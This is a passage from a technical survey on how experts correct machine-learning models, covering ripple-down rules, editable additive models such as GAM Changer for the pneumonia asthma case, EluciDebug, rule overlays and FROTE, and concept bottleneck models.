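The expert never changes or deletes an old rule. In this version of the method, the expert can protect all the stored cases by comparing the new case with just one of them. An animal reaches the toad rule only if it croaks and no earlier exception to the frog rule applies, and the frog is the only stored animal that meets both conditions. Every other stored animal gets its answer from its own rule. Compton and Jansen still rechecked all the stored cases after each change.

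Animals that nobody stored don't have this protection. The program may have classified a frog with unusually short back legs correctly before, but it now classifies that frog as a toad, which is a collateral error. The expert can add an exception to the toad rule, but only after noticing the mistake.

A later version lets one case receive several conclusions, because a pathology report often needs several comments. The program follows every branch whose condition holds, so several rules may cause the same mistake. In another of Richards's examples, one rule classifies an animal as a frog if it croaks, and another does so if it eats flies. A toad satisfies both, so each rule needs its own exception. Commercial versions add the repeated exceptions automatically. In the studies Richards reviews, corrections usually went only two or three rules deep.

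### The maintenance record in pathology

Ripple-down rules went into routine use in PEIRS, a program that commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a pathologist in training wrote about 200 rules before the launch and kept adding more until there were about 2,000. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it.

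Members of the PEIRS group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers write their own rules. One of the firm's rule bases grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule. Compton, Peters and colleagues found in the firm's logs that adding a rule remained quick regardless of the size or age of the rule base (*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*). The largest rule base in use has about 16,000 rules.

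These figures come from the firm, in which Compton has a small shareholding. They are good evidence that experts can keep correcting a rule base for years with little effort, but they don't measure how often the comments were right. The firm's customers issue more than 80% of their patient-specific reports without a human check. This saves work, but the method depends on someone noticing errors.

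The soybean and credit-scoring studies compared hand-written rules with learned ones only on data like the training data. Researchers at IBM, who used ripple-down rules to clean up Indian street addresses, also tested them on less similar data. On addresses from the same area as the training data, the rules did about as well as a decision tree, a statistical sequence model and a commercial tool. On addresses from all over India, the rules did much better. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests that this was because the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should look like. It gives no accuracy figures and favours the method throughout, but one would expect this result if the learned models had relied on local patterns.

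### Scores that add up one curve per feature

Exceptions work well when a feature is either present or absent, but a patient's risk usually changes gradually with age or temperature. A generalised additive model handles this by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results:

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₖ*(*xₖ*)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here β₀ is a constant, *x*₁ might be the patient's age, and *f*₁ is the curve that converts age into points of risk. Training fits the curves, and a person can then inspect and redraw each one. The features have to mean something to that person, so the method doesn't work directly on pixels. Concept bottleneck models address this by first using a network to estimate features that people can name.

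Suppose the model gives a patient with asthma a score of −2.4, which corresponds to an 8.3% risk of death. If the asthma term contributes −0.4 and a doctor sets it to zero, the score rises to −2.0 and the predicted risk to 11.9%. For a much sicker patient with asthma and a score of 0, the same edit would raise the predicted risk from 50% to 60%.

The edit may also affect patients who don't have asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* shifts every curve so that it averages zero over the training patients, so removing a curve leaves the average score unchanged. If one patient in ten has asthma and gets −0.4, the others must get about +0.04. Removing the whole curve also removes the +0.04, so the risk for a patient without asthma who had a score of −2.4 falls from 8.3% to 8.0%.

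### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

The asthma case that Ross and colleagues recalled began in the mid-1990s, with a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model with straight lines instead of curves.

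Another program in the project was less accurate but learned rules that people could read, including the rule that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had been keeping them alive.

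The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem in the networks, for instance by removing the feature and retraining. But they had found the problem only because another program produced readable rules, and they didn't know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more intensive care, the networks might have learned to predict a lower risk for them.

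In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model and data on 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The model had 46 single-feature curves and 10 terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. So on these data, the researchers didn't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

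The asthma curve showed the same pattern as in the 1990s. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed it too, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. Readable curves have an advantage here over the attribution maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, which rarely helped people find a spurious feature they didn't already suspect.

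Finding a wrong term is easier than choosing the right value for it. Setting the asthma term to zero makes the model ignore asthma, which still understates the danger. A doctor could instead set the term to +0.4. The patient described above would then have a score of −1.6 and a risk of 16.8%. But +0.4 would be the doctor's estimate, and the data can't confirm it because they include few patients with asthma who didn't receive intensive care.

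Either edit will probably lower accuracy on held-out patients, since asthma was associated with fewer deaths. This makes the asthma rule a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Whether the rule is a bug depends on how people use the prediction. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

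### Redrawing curves in GAM Changer

Editing an additive model used to require writing code. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced an editor in which a doctor selects part of a curve on the screen and reshapes it. In the paper's main example, the doctor replaces the learned risk of death from pneumonia between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes the editor's full set of tools. Users can drag a section of a curve up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, or prevent it from falling at any point. For the last of these, the editor finds the non-decreasing curve that changes the original least, giving more weight to values that many patients share.

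The editor has several safeguards. After each edit, it recalculates accuracy for all validation patients, those in the selected range, or a chosen group such as women. It lists the features whose values differ most between the affected patients and everyone else. For example, an edit for very old patients affects more women than men because women live longer. The editor saves each change with a note explaining it, and users can undo any change. They must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

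A physician on the research team tried the editor on a model that predicted whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children, with seven measurements such as temperature and 83 keywords from the description of the child's complaint. The physician made three changes to the temperature curve after discussing them with other researchers:

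- The risk peaked at around 96°F, although there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. The physician drew a straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F.
- The risk dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled this section.
- There were several small dips between 104°F and 105.5°F. The physician made the risk rise steadily instead.

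The physician argued that a child might die because a temperature in one of these dips kept the risk score too low, and said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

The argument is plausible, but the data can't show whether the edits were right. The labels record which children received treatment for sepsis, not which children needed it, so a dip that reflects delayed treatment will look correct in any test on the same records. The physician also belonged to the team that built the editor. Wang and colleagues separately had seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media try the editor. The data scientists found it easy to use, and editing models to comply with regulations was already common practice. This is evidence that people want such a tool and can use it, but not that their edits improve predictions.

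### Changing word weights in EluciDebug

Text classification provides better evidence on accuracy. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed that a program should explain each prediction to its user, who then corrects the explanation rather than just the answer. They first asked nine students to correct the labels on passages from a transcript and give their reasons. The students mentioned combinations of words more often than single words. They referred to relationships between words or passages 44 times, and 34 times they chose a label by ruling out the others. Most text classifiers of the time could not use such reasons.

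Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested a simpler version called EluciDebug. It sorts messages into two folders with naive Bayes, a method that multiplies probabilities:

P(folder | message) ∝ P(folder) × P(word₁ | folder) × P(word₂ | folder) × …

P(word | folder) = (real count + virtual count) / (sum of all real and virtual counts)

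The real count is how often the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages. The virtual count is normally 1, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't reduce the whole product to zero. EluciDebug displays each word's probability as a bar, and dragging the bar changes the virtual count.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur a total of 990 times in the hockey folder and 990 times in the baseball folder. "Ice" occurs four times in hockey messages and once in baseball messages. Its probabilities are 5/1,000 and 2/1,000, so each "ice" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 2.5. If a user raises the virtual count of "ice" for hockey from 1 to 16, the first probability becomes 20/1,015, and each "ice" multiplies the odds by almost 10. The edit also lowers the probability of every other word in the hockey folder by 1.5%, because the denominator has grown.

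Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with five labelled messages about hockey and five about baseball, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Forty participants saw the explanations and could edit words as well as label messages, while the other 37 could only label messages. The classifier began with the ten most informative words. For the participants who could only label, it reselected the ten best after each label.

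| Average per participant | Editing words and labelling | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed and adjusted | 34.5, 8.2 and 18.3 | None |
| F1 with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit words got a better classifier with about a quarter of the labels. With the selected words, each of their actions raised F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the other group. They removed most of the ten words the program started with and didn't report a heavier workload.

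For the fourth row, the researchers retrained the classifiers afterwards on every word in the labelled messages, and the people who had only labelled now scored higher than the people who edited words. Their labels were the same as before, so much of their low score in the third row must come from the limit of ten words. The people who edited words had no such limit and ended up with about 36 words. Still, when Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the labelling group was never ahead, even with every word included. Editing words therefore looks better when labels are scarce or time is short, and labelling when people can label quickly and the classifier can use all the words.

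The understanding test had a similar split. People who saw the explanations scored 14.1 out of 16 on how the classifier used words, but only 1.8 out of 8 on how it used folder sizes, although the same screen explained both.

### When a readable rule is still hard to fix

A readable model lets a person see a faulty term and change it, but the same fault may remain in other terms. Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma often wheeze, and hospitals treat patients with either condition more intensively. Training might then give asthma an effect of −0.4 and wheezing −0.2. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, patients with both still get −0.2 for wheezing.

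Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because wheezing would then take on part of asthma's effect. If asthma is 50 percentage points more common among patients who wheeze, the effect of wheezing would move from −0.2 to roughly −0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.4. The object rule similarly took on part of the background's effect on UrbanCars when Li and colleagues corrected only the background. Editing the asthma curve directly avoids this because it leaves the other curves unchanged. GAM Changer's list of features that differ among the affected patients should also help the doctor notice wheezing, but the doctor must still decide how much of its effect is spurious.

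Terms for pairs of features cause a similar problem. The pneumonia model has a curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and at least three terms that pair it with another feature (respiration rate, glucose or sodium). Flattening only the curve would leave those terms in place. Caruana and colleagues display each pair as a heat map, but people still have to look for all of them. The full model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and the version without pairs had an AUC of 0.854 instead of 0.857, so it may be reasonable to leave the pairs out to make editing simpler.

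Experts can also misread a curve. In the pneumonia data, the risk jumps around age 86, within the range the doctor smooths in GAM Changer. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact, since the estimates are less certain at that age. They propose training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. If it is real, smoothing it makes the predictions worse and hides a possible problem with patients' care.

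The heart-rate curve presents a different problem. It is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contain no patients in that range. Whoever recorded the data apparently entered normal heart rates as zero. If a doctor redrew this part of the curve from medical knowledge, the predictions for patients recorded the same way would not change.

Experts' judgments can be sensible but less precise than the data. In the 1990s project, medical experts divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the original measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01. This favours fitting the curves to the data and having experts change only the parts they have a specific reason to distrust. EluciDebug and GAM Changer both let the user undo an edit that turns out to be a mistake.

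Size is a harder problem. A doctor can read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in one sitting. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, of which they say fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. They explained it by showing, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to the risk. Such a list helps a doctor understand a prediction, but it would have left out the pneumonia model's asthma term, which lowered risk. Teso and colleagues describe the general tension between making an explanation complete and not overwhelming its reader.

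With ripple-down rules, each correction concerns one case and the rule that misclassified it, so experts don't need to read the whole rule base, and a base of 16,000 rules can remain easy to extend. This method doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed, so *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that the program should flag cases beyond its competence for an expert. In one version that Richards describes, the program records the range of values that have occurred with each conclusion and warns the pathologist when a new case falls outside it. Some warnings were pointless, such as those about ovulation in male patients, and the developers needed more rules to suppress them.

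The structure that makes corrections easy also limits how rules can be reused. Richards reviews a version in which experts define a concept such as "mammal" once and use it in many rules. This shortens the rule base, but changing one definition can alter conclusions elsewhere, which is the problem Compton and Jansen set out to avoid.

More recent research combines ripple-down rules with learned models. *Paul Compton's home page* describes work by Guan, Suryanto and colleagues (2023) on a credit-risk model that misclassified some training cases because it had too few similar examples. They added expert rules for those cases. The model's answer stands unless a rule gives a different one, so experts can correct the model without being able to read it.

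## Editing rules that stand in for an opaque model

The experts who corrected the credit-risk model had to write their rules from scratch. A program can make this easier by extracting rules that roughly describe what an opaque model does, so that users only have to edit the ones they disagree with. Editing such a rule changes only the description, so a separate step has to make the model follow the edited rule, either by correcting its answers as it produces them or by retraining it.

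### Extracting rules and measuring their fidelity

To extract rules, a program runs the opaque model on a set of inputs, records its answers and trains a readable model to reproduce them. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, use a rule learner called Boolean rules via column generation. It produces a set of rules for each class, and each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and". For a model that decides on loans, one of the rules might be:

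if age > 30 and income > 50,000 and education = Masters, approve

A rule's coverage is the set of cases that satisfy its conditions. Its fidelity is the share of those cases in which the model gives the same class as the rule:

fidelity = (covered cases where model and rule agree) / (all covered cases)

Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants satisfy the loan rule and the model approves 180 of them. The rule then covers 2% of applicants and has a fidelity of 90%. The model rejects the other 20, perhaps because of debts that the rule doesn't mention. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) calls a rule τ-coherent with a model if the rule's fidelity is at least τ. Under this definition, a rule that covers none of the available cases is coherent for every τ, so users need to see the coverage as well.

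### Changing the input and leaving the model alone

Suppose the bank lowers the age limit from 30 to 26. The model learned from decisions made under the old policy, so it may still reject a 28-year-old with a master's degree and an income of 60,000. Daly and colleagues correct such answers with an overlay, a layer of stored edits around the unchanged model. Each edit is a feedback rule with three parts:

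- the old rule *R*, with the condition age > 30
- the new rule *R*′, with the condition age > 26
- a transformation *T*: if the age is above 26 and at most 30, set it to 31

If *e* stands for the old conditions and *e*′ for the new ones, the transformation has to satisfy

*e*′(*x*) = 1 exactly when *e*(*T*(*x*)) = 1

In other words, an applicant meets the new conditions if and only if the altered applicant meets the old ones. The value 31 is the old limit plus a margin of 1, which developers can change. The 28-year-old's application then goes through these steps:

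1. The model rejects the application.
2. The overlay finds that the applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one, so the answer should be "approve".
3. Because the model's answer differs, the overlay changes the age to 31 and runs the model again.
4. If the user has made the rule a soft constraint, the overlay returns the model's second answer. If it is a hard constraint, the overlay returns "approve" in any case.

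The second run tests whether the model rejected the applicant because of age. The model might also reject an applicant with heavy debts at age 31, in which case the soft constraint would leave the rejection unchanged.

The hard constraint can also change decisions for applicants whom the edit didn't concern. The 20 rejected applicants over 30 satisfy both the old and the new rule. The transformation leaves their ages unchanged, so they stay rejected under the soft constraint, but the hard constraint approves all 20. That is right if the rule is the bank's actual policy. If the rule only summarizes the model with 90% fidelity, the user has overridden the model in 20 cases by changing an age limit that those applicants already met.

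Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public data sets (tic-tac-toe positions, banknotes, breast tumours and a bank's marketing calls), with logistic regression as the model. They simulated the user with rules learned from all the data, including the test cases, so the results show what an unusually well-informed user could achieve. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retraining runs and usually did better than hard ones, because they still used what the model had learned about other features. Hard constraints did better on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the outcome.

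The soft overlay works less well the more the wanted behaviour differs from the model's, because it can return only an answer that the model already gives to the altered input. If the model has never learned to approve people with master's degrees, changing 28 to 31 won't help. In one experiment, Daly and colleagues trained the overlay's model on 2% of the data and never retrained it, while they retrained another copy on newly labelled examples, added ten at a time. The retrained copy quickly overtook the soft overlay, but the hard overlay quickly overtook the retrained copy. The researchers suggest that developers could use a growing gap between the soft and hard answers to decide when to retrain.

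### Generating examples that obey the rule

Stored edits can also pile up until the overlay is hard to maintain and slows down predictions. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, therefore put the edited rule into the training data and retrain the model. Their feedback rule consists only of conditions and a class, without the old version. For the loan example, it is "if age > 26 and income > 50,000 and education = Masters, approve". Their method, also called FROTE, works as follows:

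1. Find the training examples that the rule covers. If their labels disagree with the rule, relabel or remove them, provided the user allows this.
2. Choose some of the covered examples as starting points. If there are fewer than six, drop conditions from the rule until enough examples qualify.
3. For each starting point, pick one of its five nearest neighbours and create a new example between the two. Make sure that it satisfies the full rule, and give it the rule's class.
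4. Retrain the model on the enlarged data. Keep the new examples if the model's score improves, and discard them if it doesn't.
5. Repeat until the number of new examples or of retraining runs reaches a limit.

For instance, combining an applicant aged 28 with an income of 60,000 and a neighbour aged 30 with an income of 80,000 could give a new example aged 29 with an income of 70,000, labelled "approve". For features without a numerical order, such as occupation, the new example gets the most common value among the neighbours. Labelling functions also turn a rule into training labels, but they label real cases rather than invented ones.

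The score in step 4 combines obedience to the rules with accuracy elsewhere. On test data, Alkan and colleagues calculate it as

score = Σᵣ P(rule *r* covers a case) × agreement with *r* + P(no rule covers a case) × F1 outside the rules

Agreement is the same fraction as fidelity, but now the model has to change to fit the rule, not the rule to fit the model. Suppose a rule covers 10% of applicants, and retraining raises agreement from 40% to 90% while F1 outside the rule falls from 0.90 to 0.89. The score rises from 0.85 to 0.891. If F1 outside the rule fell to 0.84 instead, the score would drop to 0.846 despite the gain in agreement, because nine times as many applicants are outside the rule as inside it.

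FROTE and the overlay handle some edits differently. Suppose the bank instead raises the age limit from 26 to 30. The overlay stores both versions of the rule, so it treats the edit as an instruction to reject applicants aged 27 to 30, and its transformation sets their age to 25. FROTE's rule, "if age > 30 and income > 50,000 and education = Masters, approve", doesn't cover these applicants, so the new examples don't train the model to reject them. The user would have to write a second rule for ages 27 to 30.

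A loosened rule causes different problems in FROTE. "Age > 26" also covers everyone over 30, so relabelling would turn their past rejections into approvals, much as the hard overlay does. Many of the new examples could also be of people over 30, most of whom the model already approves. Limiting the rule to ages 27 to 30 would avoid both problems.

### Obedience to the rule and accuracy outside it

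Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE with logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on eight public data sets, including census records, wines and mushrooms. They made the feedback rules by extracting rules from a model and altering them at random, for example by reversing a comparison. Each rule covered between 5% and 25% of the data. The tests therefore measured how well a model's predictions matched an arbitrary rule, not whether users' rules improved its decisions.

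Agreement with the rules rose for every model on every data set, by 2.4 to 35.4 percentage points for logistic regression and by 0.2 to 7.4 points for random forests. Logistic regression gained more, but its F1 on cases outside the rules fell by up to 0.026, while the average change for the two tree-based models was never more than 0.001. This is consistent with how the models work. A logistic regression has a single weight for age, so approving more 28-year-olds with master's degrees also affects 28-year-olds without them, whereas a tree can add a branch for one group.

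The new examples helped even after relabelling. They helped most when the training data contained no cases that the rules covered, because there was then nothing to relabel. The improvement persisted with up to 20 rules.

Alkan and colleagues also compared FROTE with the overlay, using three rules at a time. The table gives the average changes for random forests on two of the data sets.

| Method | Breast tumours: agreement | Breast tumours: F1 outside the rules | Mushrooms: agreement | Mushrooms: F1 outside the rules |
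|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft overlay | +0.5 points | 0.000 | +2.1 points | 0.000 |
| Hard overlay | +7.1 points | −0.299 | +20.5 points | −0.166 |
| FROTE | +9.7 points | −0.002 | +4.0 points | 0.000 |

The soft overlay barely changed the models' behaviour. This supports Daly and colleagues' warning, because the altered rules were often far from anything the models had learned. On the mushroom data, the hard overlay produced much more agreement than FROTE but made results elsewhere much worse.

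That drop is surprising, because a rule shouldn't affect cases it doesn't cover. It probably arises partly because the hard overlay gives the opposite class to any case that satisfies the old rule but not the new one, while FROTE's score still counts the original label as correct for those cases. If so, some of the gap comes from the two interpretations of an edit rather than from the difference between correcting answers and retraining.

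Retraining with FROTE didn't always work better than the overlay. On the census records, the soft overlay raised a random forest's overall score by 0.114, while FROTE raised it by 0.036. The overlay also takes effect immediately, but FROTE may need many retraining runs (up to 200 in these experiments). A bank could reasonably use the overlay on the day its policy changes and retrain later.

### What people do with editable rules

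None of these experiments involved real users. *AIMEE* (2022) presents a tool, the AI Model Explorer and Editor, in which users edit extracted rules. The tool then relabels the data, adds synthetic examples, retrains the model, and shows a readable comparison of the old and new versions. *AIMEE* (2023) reports two user studies with a total of 23 participants, who interpreted the rules correctly, saw both benefits and drawbacks in working with them, and suggested ways that rules could help teams collaborate.

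Someone who reads a rule correctly may still misjudge what an edit will do. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo studied this with 21 health professionals and students, who edited rules used alongside a neural network that assesses stroke patients' arm movements. The network stayed fixed, and the program averaged its probabilities with those of three simple rules about movement measurements. Before saving an edit, participants saw a forecast of how performance would change. In one condition, they also saw how the edit would shift patients' positions on a map that placed similar cases close together.

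Edits made with the map improved performance for the patient concerned by 36.4%, compared with 11.5% for edits made without it. But when Lee and Teo pooled the feedback across patients, the edits made with the map lowered performance by 5.1% relative to the original model, while those made without it raised performance by 2.4%. The map apparently helped people tailor their edits to one patient in ways that made the model worse for others. If an edit will apply to everyone, its preview should therefore include more than the case that prompted it.

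Lee and Teo's rules came from therapists' labels rather than from the network's answers, so they provided an independent check on the network. Disagreement between the rules and the network was a better sign of a network error than the network's low confidence. Participants who saw these disagreements made the right assessment 82.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% when they saw only the network's answer and the usual explanation. Rules that copied the network perfectly, including its errors, would never have disagreed with it and so could not have warned participants. High-fidelity rules help people find out what a model does, but people also need some independent evidence to judge whether it is right.

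Users also have trouble choosing the numbers in a rule. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) first watched 14 university students write rules to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. The students often asked for help with thresholds. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over more accurate ones, and one said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

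Chen and colleagues then built CoExplain, which summarises a neural network as a decision tree that users can edit. It converts the edited tree back into an equivalent network, so ordinary training can adjust the thresholds or, if the user asks, rearrange the branches. CoExplain's suggestions come from this training rather than from a language model. In a study with 43 participants, people who could edit the rules understood the model better than people who could only read them, and the model's reasoning was closer to their own. With the suggestions, they needed fewer edits and less time. However, a model that reasons more like its users is an improvement only if the users know the subject, and the students in the first study were not experts on heart disease.

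### When two rules conflict

Two rules conflict if some case satisfies both and they assign it to different classes. This can happen before anyone edits the rules. One rule that Daly and colleagues extracted from the marketing data predicts that a client will not open a deposit account if the previous campaign didn't succeed and the call lasted at most 368 seconds. Another predicts that the client will open one if the call lasted more than 280 seconds and employment was falling sharply. A 300-second call satisfies both rules if their other conditions hold.

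Edits add more conflicts. Suppose one expert lowers the age limit for applicants with master's degrees, and another adds the rule "if the applicant has missed three payments, reject". A 28-year-old with a master's degree, a sufficient income and three missed payments now matches both rules. Daly and colleagues assume that someone has already removed such conflicts. If nobody has, the overlay's answer can depend on the order in which it checks the rules.

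Alkan and colleagues offer three solutions for conflicting rules. The user can exclude the overlap from both rules, so that the model learns about these applicants only from the original data. FROTE can instead apply a third rule to the overlap that labels, say, half of the new examples "approve" and half "reject". Or the experts can agree on an answer. The mixed labels represent the disagreement fairly, but the model will still approve or reject each applicant, based on other features. Conflicts can become hard to avoid as rules accumulate. For some data sets, Alkan and colleagues could not assemble 15 or 20 conflict-free rules, although they altered rules at random, which probably made conflicts more common than among experts' rules.

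Rago and Martinez propose a more systematic approach based on belief-change theory, a branch of logic about how a set of statements should change when a new one contradicts it. They treat the known cases and the extracted rules as existing knowledge and the user's feedback as the new statement. Which gives way depends on the stage of the model's life:

- During development, the feedback wins. If the rule about missed payments came first, the developer's new rule for master's degrees would override it.
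- During evaluation by several users, either side may change. The group might accept the new rule only for applicants with fewer than three missed payments, or weaken the rule about missed payments instead.
- After deployment, existing knowledge wins. The new rule can fill gaps, but it can't override the rule about missed payments.

At every stage, an edit should remove an old rule only if that rule contributes to a conflict with the new one, so that unrelated rules are kept.

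Accepting part of a rule is often a sensible compromise, but Rago and Martinez warn that it can introduce bias. If the accepted part covers only an ethnic minority, for example, a rule that the user meant for everyone will apply to that group alone. If the system gives priority to existing knowledge, users may also see their corrections ignored and stop making them. Teso and colleagues therefore list "always honoring feedback" among the principles for such systems.

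The theory also leaves the model unchanged, so each accepted edit can move the rules further from what the model does. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this drift by the fall in fidelity and using it to decide when to retrain. They have not tested the approach in experiments, and their analysis assumes that extracted rules need 100% fidelity, which the original loan rule, with its 20 exceptions, does not have.

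## Removing or changing concepts inside a network

A developer can edit a loan rule to refer to age and income because the data contain a column for each. A photograph has no column for "grass" or "hump", so a developer who wants to edit a rule about grass first has to find where the network represents it. The developer can train a network that computes named concepts as intermediate steps, or search an ordinary network for internal features and name them afterwards.

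### A layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a network *g* estimates named concepts from the input *x*, and a second function *f* predicts the class from those estimates alone:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The idea is older, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that such models could be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The paper tested them on knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 grades when grading arthritis on a four-level scale, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

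The training procedure affects whether the concepts keep their meaning. Koh and colleagues trained *f* on the true concept labels, trained it on *g*'s estimates, or trained *f* and *g* together with a weight on concept accuracy. Training them together gave the best results on birds. But when they set the weight too low on the X-rays, replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

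They also tested whether a bottleneck reduces reliance on the background. Each bird species had its own type of background in the training images, and they shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it than for predicting a species. An error rate near 50% is still high, which suggests that much of the reliance on the background remained.

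### Correcting one photograph or all of them

Suppose a bottleneck model for cows and camels estimates two concepts between 0 and 1, a hump *h* and sand *s*, and computes

camel score = 4*h* + 2*s* − 3

It answers "camel" if the score is above zero. The table shows three photographs taken on sand, so *s* is 1 for each.

| Photograph | Hump estimate | Original score | Score without sand | Score without sand, constant −2 |
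|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in front of a rounded dune | 0.9 | 2.6 (camel) | 0.6 (camel) | 1.6 (camel) |
| Cow with a slightly raised back | 0.4 | 0.6 (camel) | −1.4 (cow) | −0.4 (cow) |
| Camel partly behind a bush | 0.6 | 1.4 (camel) | −0.6 (cow) | 0.4 (camel) |

A person can correct the first photograph by setting its hump estimate to 0, which lowers the score to −1, but this doesn't affect the second cow. Setting the weight on sand to 0 corrects the second cow and others like it, but causes the camel to be misclassified. Retraining could fix that by moving the constant from −3 to −2. The cow in front of the dune is still misclassified after both changes because its hump estimate is wrong.

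Koh and colleagues studied corrections that apply to one input at a time. When they supplied the true values of two X-ray concepts, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. They took these values from the data set, so the result assumes a radiologist whose corrections always match the data set's labels. If the model relies on a spurious concept, the radiologist would have to intervene again for every new patient.

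### Removing a concept and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra therefore let an expert remove a concept for all inputs. They tested two kinds of bottleneck model that need no concept labels. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200 concepts and shows each one to the user as a set of similar image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score written concepts such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and relies on only 10 to 30 of them. Six computer science graduate students marked the spurious concepts.

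Removing a concept sets its weight to zero, but that may not be enough. Other concepts may carry the same information, as wheezing did for asthma, or the model may have relied so heavily on the background that it never gave the useful concepts much weight. The second step, which Enouen and Galhotra call CBDebug, uses the expert's choices to change the training data:

1. Record the model's scores for the removed concepts on every training image.
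2. Shuffle the class labels to make a second data set in which these scores no longer predict the class. Train a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given pair of scores and label comes from the shuffled set.
3. Give each image the weight η/(1 − η).
4. Add removed concepts to images with low weights, for instance by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. Keep the label.
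5. Retrain the model on the weighted and altered images.

In the set of 200 cow and camel photographs, 47.5% of the original pairs are cows on grass, compared with 25% after shuffling. If the small classifier estimates these shares correctly, each cow on grass gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the original pairs, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.025, or 10. A cow on sand therefore gets 19 times the weight of a cow on grass, the same ratio as when the developer balanced the groups by hand.

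Enouen and Galhotra report the following worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the spurious feature is whether the animal is indoors or outdoors.

| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
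| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because the smaller model had few useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining often restored the old rule using different concepts. For waterbirds, the most important concepts included "beach" and "harbor" before removal, and "water" after removal and ordinary retraining. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for each kind of bird all described the birds.

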